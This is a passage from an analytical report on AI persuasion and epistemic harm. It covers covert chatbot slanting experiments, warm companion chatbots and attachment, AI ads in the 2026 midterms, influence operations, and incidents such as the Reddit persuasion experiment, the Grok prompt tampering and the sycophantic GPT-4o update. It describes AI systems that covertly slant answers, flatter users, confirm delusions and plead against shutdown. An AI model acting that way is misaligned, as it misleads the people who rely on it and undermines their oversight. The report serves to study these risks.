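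The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. Its effect was 0.10 three weeks later and an estimated 0.06 to 0.08 between five and eight weeks later. By nine weeks it was 0.03, which could have been chance.

In the survey, people who had used the slanted version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations at first and about 0.10 eight weeks later. People's beliefs about what scientists think affect how they judge later claims on the subject, so distorting those beliefs could do more damage than changing an opinion. However, the researchers did not preregister this experiment's analysis, and by the ninth week this difference, too, could have been due to chance.

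The two experiments differ mainly in who brought up the subject. The basic-income chatbot had to steer unrelated conversations towards its topic without arousing suspicion, whereas the social-media chatbot only had to give a bad answer to a user's question. The social-media result is therefore the better guide to how the slanted answer about the inspection law would affect each person who asked.

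It doesn't show how many people would ask. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Even the midterm elections, only weeks away, came up in 0.7%.

### Do laboratory experiments exaggerate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that they probably do, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. Before their results appeared, Simon had argued similarly that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

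The conclusion is well supported for a company that quietly adds an instruction to its chatbot. The single topic chosen strengthens it, since a covert campaign on abortion would have had fewer chances to raise the subject and would have met firmer opinions. But a company might not limit itself to one topic. A general slant to the left or right could affect answers about schools, crime, taxes and history, and many small shifts in the same direction might add up. Outside auditors would also have far more answers in which to detect such a slant.

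The limit of one brief remark per conversation matters more. Velez and colleagues imposed it because people can tell that a chatbot is trying to persuade them when it lectures. Even with this limit, the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were being paid to use it. A company with a very popular product might accept this reaction for a few weeks before an important vote.

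The covert chatbot also relied on instructions rather than special training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make models up to 51% more persuasive, but an increase of that size would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05. Training would make a larger difference if it taught the model to find more opportunities to persuade, or to build the slant into its ordinary answers without changing the subject.

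The tenfold gap between the two methods also partly reflects when the researchers measured them. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, 0.36 would fall to 0.14, about four times the covert effect. A company could also continue its covert campaign indefinitely, but few people would have the open conversation twice.

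Some features of the study could have made the covert chatbot look stronger than it would be in practice, and others weaker. Paying participants for ten conversations a week probably gave it extra openings to persuade them. But participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard, and four weeks is a short time to come to trust an assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters ended up in the experiment, and they were more politically engaged than most.

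None of this applies to an AI system whose job is to advise on the subject it wants to mislead people about. An engineer who reads a model's test reports, or a politician with an AI adviser, hears from it on that subject every day. The public is protected from a chatbot with a hidden opinion about basic income because the subject rarely comes up, but the few people a misaligned AI would most need to deceive don't have that protection.

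The experiment also barely tested for epistemic corruption. The closest measure was trust in the platform, which after eight weeks was as high in the covert group as in the others. People who had used a slanted chatbot noticed a little bias but trusted it no less. This is mildly concerning, but the slant did not affect most of what the chatbot had told them, so continuing to trust it may have been reasonable.

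### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Trust might grow faster if people come to see a chatbot as a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by AISI and the University of Oxford in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of the same model (Llama 3.1 70B) with different levels of warmth, using a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The coldest version was formal, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and half debated UK policy.

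In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the novelty wore off, and by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. People with a warm version were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and sadness rose over the month in all the groups, mostly in the last week. They also became more interested in using AI for companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the typical commercial model of 2025 was almost as warm.

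At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye for no extra pay, which 44% took. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Some of this was probably politeness, since people said goodbye to the cold versions about as often as to the warm ones.

Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of dependence by identifying people who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder to leave it. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. One more person showed it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 among those who also discussed personal matters. A month of warm conversations did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives.

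Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, calls such patterns addiction-like. That is a strong term for this evidence, because the classification counts any fall in liking and any rise in sadness, however small. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

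After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were also 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, although most still thought they are not. Among people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. The comparison isn't exact, because any effect of that one conversation had a month to fade. The chatbot had behaved as though it had feelings, but it had not argued that AI is conscious. A month of friendly conversation could therefore make some users more receptive if a companion chatbot pleaded not to be shut down, as in Barnes's scenario.

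### Attachment and trust

A person can be sad to lose a chatbot without believing what it says. Participants in the AISI trial found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Reliance, measured by how far participants wanted the chatbot's help between sessions and used its information or advice, was only 2.7 points higher for the warm versions.

The subject of conversation had a larger effect. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month, even though the personal group rated their conversations as less helpful. This looks like growing dependence on a source that people do not find especially useful, although the questions about reliance suit personal problems better than policy debates, which produce little advice to act on.

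In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis, and dependence could equally have increased their trust.

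A more direct reason to worry about warmth is that it can come with sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard questions, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. These settings covered a slightly wider range than those used with participants. The chatbot that people grow attached to may therefore also be the one most likely to tell them they are right. Developers who rely on ratings from single conversations would tend to select for such a chatbot, because that is when warmth is most appealing.

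No one yet knows whether attached users are easier to mislead. In the AISI trial, participants discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot in weekly tasks, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper. In the basic-income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

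## Records from elections, influence operations and everyday conversations

In both of these field experiments, researchers paid people to keep talking to a chatbot. Outside experiments, people can ignore whatever an AI sends them, and records of real use show how often they do. But nobody randomly assigns who gets the messages, so these records rarely show what effect the messages had.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

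Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems made no visible difference to the US midterm elections of November 2026, which were a good opportunity to use them if they can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, and they lost badly. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% replied.

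Tadepalli's $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers find AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals and deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) had identified 164 ads costing just under $80 million, and it warned that this was an undercount. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so the project probably missed many.

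The known AI ads still account for less than 3% of all advertising spending for the election, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) summarises reporting by Poynter, a journalism institute, in which 90% is the Republican share of the ads, which may differ from the Republican share of the money.

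After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas.

Talarico's victory shows why an election result is weak evidence about persuasion. He won although only 33% of the ad spending in the Texas race in late October, and 27% earlier that month, favoured the Democrats. Anyone who concludes from his win that AI ads don't work would have to conclude much the same about ordinary ads. Other things probably mattered more, and nobody can rerun the election without the deepfakes to see whether he would have won by more.

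Polling errors don't show whether AI ads changed votes either. Suppose Republicans gained half a point from AI ads after the last polls but lost four and a half to unexpectedly high Democratic turnout. The polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points. An ad that changed minds in September would not show up as a polling error, because October's polls would include its effect. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) had already counted $137 million of the eventual $187 million in spending by mid-October.

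The result is evidence against very large effects. If AI ads had moved voters by ten points, Republicans would probably not have done so badly. But an effect of one point, enough to decide a close race, would not be detectable from the result.

Ads with AI-generated pictures are also a poor test of the ability that the laboratory experiments measured, because viewers can't ask questions or get answers to their objections. Chatbots that text voters are a better test.

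### Chatbots that text voters

In AI-powered text canvassing, a campaign sends voters a short message and a language model handles any replies, using material the campaign has approved. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them in his campaign for Congress even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

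All the available response rates come from campaigns or from companies that sell the service.

| Who supplied the figure | What they counted | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign cited by Tadepalli | Voters who replied | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, a texting company | People who replied | 5–10% |
| Vector Political | Conversations per text sent | about 1% |
| Defend Our Courts, a campaign group | Voters who replied | about 1% |

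Vector Political's figures come from NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, which reported that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The company's two rates are compatible if each person received between five and ten texts. The last row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio, which reported that Defend Our Courts had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of a Wisconsin Supreme Court candidate and received just over 10,000 replies.

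Tadepalli, who took the 1.7% figure from CBS News, writes that 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Vector Political gave NPR the same range for exchanges of ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes. The ten-text threshold is the safer basis for an estimate.

If 15% of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin exchanged ten or more texts, the chatbot had 1,500 real conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If the chatbot changed votes at the same rate, which is a generous assumption, it would have won over 720 people, or about one in every 1,500 it texted.

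However, low response rates don't show that AI is bad at persuading people. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if someone answers. The rates therefore mostly measure how many people answer political texts, which many voters find irritating. None of these campaigns reported how human texters would have done with the same voters. To measure persuasion, a campaign could take the people who reply, randomly assign each to continue with an AI, a human or no one, and then survey all three groups.

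### Voters who ask for advice

A chatbot doesn't have to compete for a voter's attention if the voter starts the conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who was unsure whom to support for mayor of Los Angeles and asked Claude, which advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 people by the polling firm Change Research, weighted to represent registered voters. In it, 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. They took the survey online after seeing a digital ad or receiving a text, so respondents may use technology more than most voters do. They were also predicting their own behaviour six months before the election.

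Even so, 15% is far more than the roughly 1% who answer a campaign's chatbot. If a slanted answer moved each person who read it by 2 points, slanted answers from the chatbots that voters already consult would move the average voter by 0.3 points, while a texting campaign with the same slant would move its average recipient by 0.02. There is no evidence that any company slanted its chatbot's answers about the midterms, but records of campaign spending and response rates would not reveal it if one had.

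### Influence operations that developers caught

Governments and companies also try to change opinion covertly, often through fake accounts. AI developers publish reports on influence operations that have used their models. OpenAI has done so since 2024, covering operations run from countries including Russia, China and Iran.

These reports often grade an operation on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. It has six levels, based on how far a message travels:

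1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news organisations pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or some other concrete action, or to a call for violence.

Suppose fake accounts spread a rumour that a town's water is poisoned. If only the members of one local Facebook group see it, the operation is at level 1. It reaches level 4 if a national newspaper reports the rumour as fact, and level 6 if the town shuts off the water.

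None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, according to Tadepalli. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those operations used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence of what a skilled operator could do with a model from 2026.

In 2025 Anthropic described a more sophisticated commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The operators seemed to want long, steady contact with ordinary users instead of a large audience for one message. Such an operation could score low on the Breakout Scale even if it was working as intended.

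The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many minds it changes. A false story that millions of people see and laugh at could reach level 5, while a private message that convinces ten generals to join a coup would not register until they acted. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has surveyed the people who read the posts.

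Operations that developers catch may also be less skilful than those they miss. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilful. A developer that catches 60% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilful ones will report 48 clumsy operations and one skilful one. A reader would conclude that about 2% of operations are skilful, when the true share is 20%. Operators who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers won't appear in any developer's records.

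The opposite bias is also plausible. An operation that reaches millions attracts journalists, researchers and the platforms' own investigators, so the most successful operations may be the hardest to hide. This applies mainly to operations that need a large audience.

### What Claude's conversations show

Election results and takedown reports cover deliberate attempts to influence people, but chatbots can also distort a user's beliefs without anyone intending it. Anthropic and its academic collaborators carried out the largest study of this in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

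The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which someone ends up with inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to have these effects.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
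| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Distorted actions | The user asks for advice on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest and wrote summaries that left out identifying details.

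Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for her. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to tell the chatbot.

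About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall average understates how common the problem is in personal conversations.

Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with users, and less often by inventing facts. The next most common problem was false precision, such as giving an exact probability for something nobody could know. In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it, and built a more elaborate theory on it. This resembles the biased sampling that Batista and Griffiths studied with number sequences, but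 the stakes were much higher.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The people who leave ratings may not be typical, but this is what the argument about training on human approval predicts. The researchers also tested a model of the kind that developers use to reward chatbots during post-training. Although it was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

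In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

### From a low rate to a large number

A rate of 0.076% sounds negligible, but chatbots hold an enormous number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

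100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

Over a year, that comes to about 28 million conversations, though one troubled user could account for dozens of them. The calculation also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and that their users have similar conversations.

Small classification errors also matter at this scale. If the model that rated the conversations wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of those given by human raters. But this test counts a rating of "severe" as a match when the human chose "moderate", so it doesn't show how accurate the severe rate is. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward, which lowers the estimate. The true number could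 therefore be well above or below 76,000, but a total of only a few hundred would be surprising.

The study has no comparison group. Someone who believes that her neighbours are spying on her may have believed it before she opened Claude, and might have found agreement on an internet forum instead. The researchers also did not measure anyone's reasoning over time. They define disempowerment by what happens in a particular situation, which they distinguish from a loss of ability. A user could be badly misled once and reason as well as ever the next day. The logs include cases where everyday chatbots strengthened false beliefs, but researchers cannot tell from them how often this leads to epistemic corruption.

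### Why the laboratory and the world seem to disagree

Tadepalli explains the missing effects by arguing that AI can win an argument but cannot make people listen. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, tend to treat the AI as a trusted source, and may not hold their opinions very strongly. Outside experiments, a political canvasser has to keep people from closing the door, and a social media post has to compete with everything else on the screen. Tadepalli also sees this as a warning about AI progress more broadly, because a system that does very well on a measurable task may not do well at the messier task that the measurable one is meant to represent.

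Simon also counts attention among several bottlenecks, but thinks changing an existing opinion is even harder than getting someone's attention. These limits would also hinder good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking. But Simon takes the laboratory results seriously and doesn't conclude that AI persuasion is harmless.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defends a lower estimate of AI's real-world persuasive ability, giving more weight to an overall impression of its effects there than to the experiments. Linch and Simon disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes gaining attention and building relationships, while Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle. Depending on the definition, someone could use the same facts to describe current AI as a superhuman persuader that few people listen to or as a mediocre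 persuader that argues very well.

In one of Linch's examples, AI seemed more persuasive outside the laboratory than in it. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Paid raters put its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts did better than about 98% of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim.

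The two tests used different measures, so the gap between 78 and 98 doesn't mean much. But the Reddit result shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory who don't know they are talking to a machine. It also fits Tadepalli's explanation, because people on that forum have asked for arguments and intend to read them.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI persuasion depends most on whether people are already paying attention, and less on whether they are in a laboratory. Campaign texts and fake accounts mostly reach people who aren't paying attention. A chatbot that answers a voter's question has her attention from the start, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment on social media, and so does an AI adviser. The weak results from the midterms are good news about propaganda, but they are very little evidence about how chatbots and AI advisers affect the people who consult them.

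### Could successful influence go unnoticed?

Another reply to Tadepalli is that the most effective covert influence would leave few traces. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) recalls that in 2016 Donald Trump's campaign publicly dismissed the use of data while relying heavily on digital advertising and Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned this only later, and the essay predicts that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not be known until 2027 or later. Companies that sell AI texting also told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public.

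These examples show that campaigns can hide what they are doing, but not that it works. Cambridge Analytica's methods became public, but its effect on the election is still in doubt. If we treat every failure to find influence as a sign that it is well hidden, no evidence could count against the reply.

How much the silence matters depends on how likely a successful campaign would be to get caught. Suppose that, before the midterms, an observer thought there was a 20% chance of a large and effective covert AI campaign. If such a campaign had a 40% chance of exposure by now, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to 13%:

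(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.13

If it had a 90% chance of exposure, the same silence should lower her estimate to about 2%.

Researchers could measure that chance. With a platform's permission, they could run harmless operations from fake accounts, such as promoting an invented brand of tea, and count how many the platform's investigators found. The lack of exposed campaigns would be strong evidence that few exist if the investigators caught 90 out of 100 test operations, including the carefully hidden ones, but very weak evidence if they caught only ten.

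Influence through a popular chatbot should be easier to rule out, because the chatbot has to give slanted answers to many people. Auditors could ask it the same questions every week from ordinary-looking accounts and look for changes before an election. Researchers could also survey users of different chatbots repeatedly over several years. If one company's chatbot were substantially changing its users' opinions, those opinions should drift away from the opinions of similar people who use a rival. Repeatedly finding neither slant nor drift would be strong evidence against large hidden effects, though a small slant on one subject, or one shown only to a few chosen users, could still escape notice.

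## Incidents in which AI misled people outside the laboratory

Several cases of AI misleading people came to light in 2025 and 2026. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and often how. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because people report only the influence they notice. They also rarely show whether the AI caused any harm that followed, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without it.

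### The secret experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers secretly tested GPT-4o on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025, using dozens of accounts, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025). They reviewed the AI's comments before posting them.

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers also used a second AI to read the earlier posts of the people they were replying to. 404 Media later reported that this AI tried to infer their age, race, gender, location and politics to make the replies more effective.

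When a comment changes a forum member's mind, the member can award the commenter a "delta". According to a draft of the study described in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

The AI comments could draw on false identities, guesses about the reader and ordinary arguments. The overall figure doesn't separate their effects, so this large difference doesn't show that the AI argued better. Few human commenters would pretend to be a trauma counsellor, and the pretence matters because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a stranger's life story on trust.

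In this case, the researchers deceived people, using the AI as a tool. The established harm is that they lied to people and experimented on them without consent. Nobody has shown that the comments left anyone with lasting false beliefs.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and then alerted the forum's 3.8 million members, as Ho (2025) reported. The moderators complained to the university and demanded that the results never be published, according to BGR. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that the study was low-risk and could benefit online communities. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

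The secrecy had a scientific advantage, because people who know they are in a persuasion experiment may be on their guard. But Velez and colleagues dealt with this problem by getting participants' consent without telling them which topic the chatbot would push. It is also hard to see why testing whether AI can write persuasive arguments required posing as a survivor of sexual assault.

The experiment illustrates the risk to shared ways of reasoning. Discussion on the forum depends on members assuming that the strangers there are people describing their own views and experiences. Anyone who learned about the experiment had good reason to doubt the next survivor's story, even if it was true. This is the rational loss of confidence that Blake-Turner described, although nobody measured whether members' trust fell.

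### Grok and the unauthorised instruction

For several hours in May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported. The claims were false, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, xAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that worked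 around the clock. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

Grok told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. This would be weak evidence alone, because chatbots often invent explanations for their own output, but xAI confirmed in its statement that there had been an instruction. It is not established who wrote the instruction or whether anyone senior knew about it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025), so at the very least its controls were poor.

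The deception came from a person who could edit Grok's instructions, and it did not require Grok to have an aim of its own. Grok brought up South Africa with users who had not asked about it. The established harm is small. Many people read false claims, but there is no evidence that they believed them, and they noticed the subject at once because it was so out of place.

The instruction would have been harder to detect if it had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa. Far fewer people would have seen the claims, but those who did would have had less reason to be suspicious. Velez and colleagues' experiment on social media suggests that a slanted answer to a user's own question has much more effect than a remark inserted into an unrelated conversation.

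The episode illustrates how the people who run a chatbot could damage public reasoning, because one unapproved edit could change what a popular chatbot told everyone. It was not a step towards an AI takeover. Publishing the system prompt makes such an edit easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the instructions are good. In July 2025, after xAI had published the prompts, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after another change to them, and the company removed the new directive.

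### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users reported that it had even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI does not seem to have wanted this behaviour. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

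OpenAI's explanation is close to the theoretical argument about training on human approval. In post-training, the company scores a model's replies using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

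Suppose a user says he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. The main signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply wins:

candid: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

flattering: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

If the ratings count for half, the flattering reply wins 7 points to 6. It takes the lead once their share passes 37.5%, so a developer who raised the share from 35% to 40% could unintentionally make the training reward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

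OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model did well on automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, a decision it later said was wrong. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

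This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it. It is fairly credible because it describes the company's own mistake in judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal pointed to changes in them as another possible cause. The training and the prompt changes could both have contributed.

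ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but nobody has established how many acted on bad advice that weekend. The case mainly illustrates the risk to people's judgement, and shows that ordinary commercial training can create that risk by accident.

The incident is also somewhat relevant to takeover. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted. The model was misaligned in that limited sense, but there is no sign that it was hiding anything or seeking power. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that was obvious to the public within two days, so they would probably have done worse against a model that concealed its faults.

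### Delusions: what doctors have reported

Much more serious reports involve people who became deluded, or more deeply deluded, while talking to a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department during a drug-induced manic episode. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

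*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Because drugs brought on the first man's episode and the 19-year-old was already ill, these cases are evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not that it can create one in a healthy person.

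Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest how the reinforcement might work. A chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, produces material tailored to that user, and agrees without checking the claims against reality. People have long included technology in their delusions. A man who thinks the television is sending him messages gets no reply when he asks it what they mean, but a chatbot can supply new details each time. Augustin and colleagues offer this as a framework for research. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar account, which they call provisional, in which the user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

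### Delusions: what the lawsuits allege

People suing OpenAI make stronger claims. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems, Fortune (2025) reported. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who is suing the company, had used ChatGPT for emails and other work for nearly two years. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), he alleges that the chatbot began to induce delusions in May 2025 and that the resulting crisis damaged his health, finances and reputation.

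Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, who had never used ChatGPT and whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that over months of conversations ChatGPT turned him against her when it should have challenged his delusions, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025).

In February 2026 a California court agreed to coordinate twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This procedural step doesn't mean that the court found any of the claims to be true.

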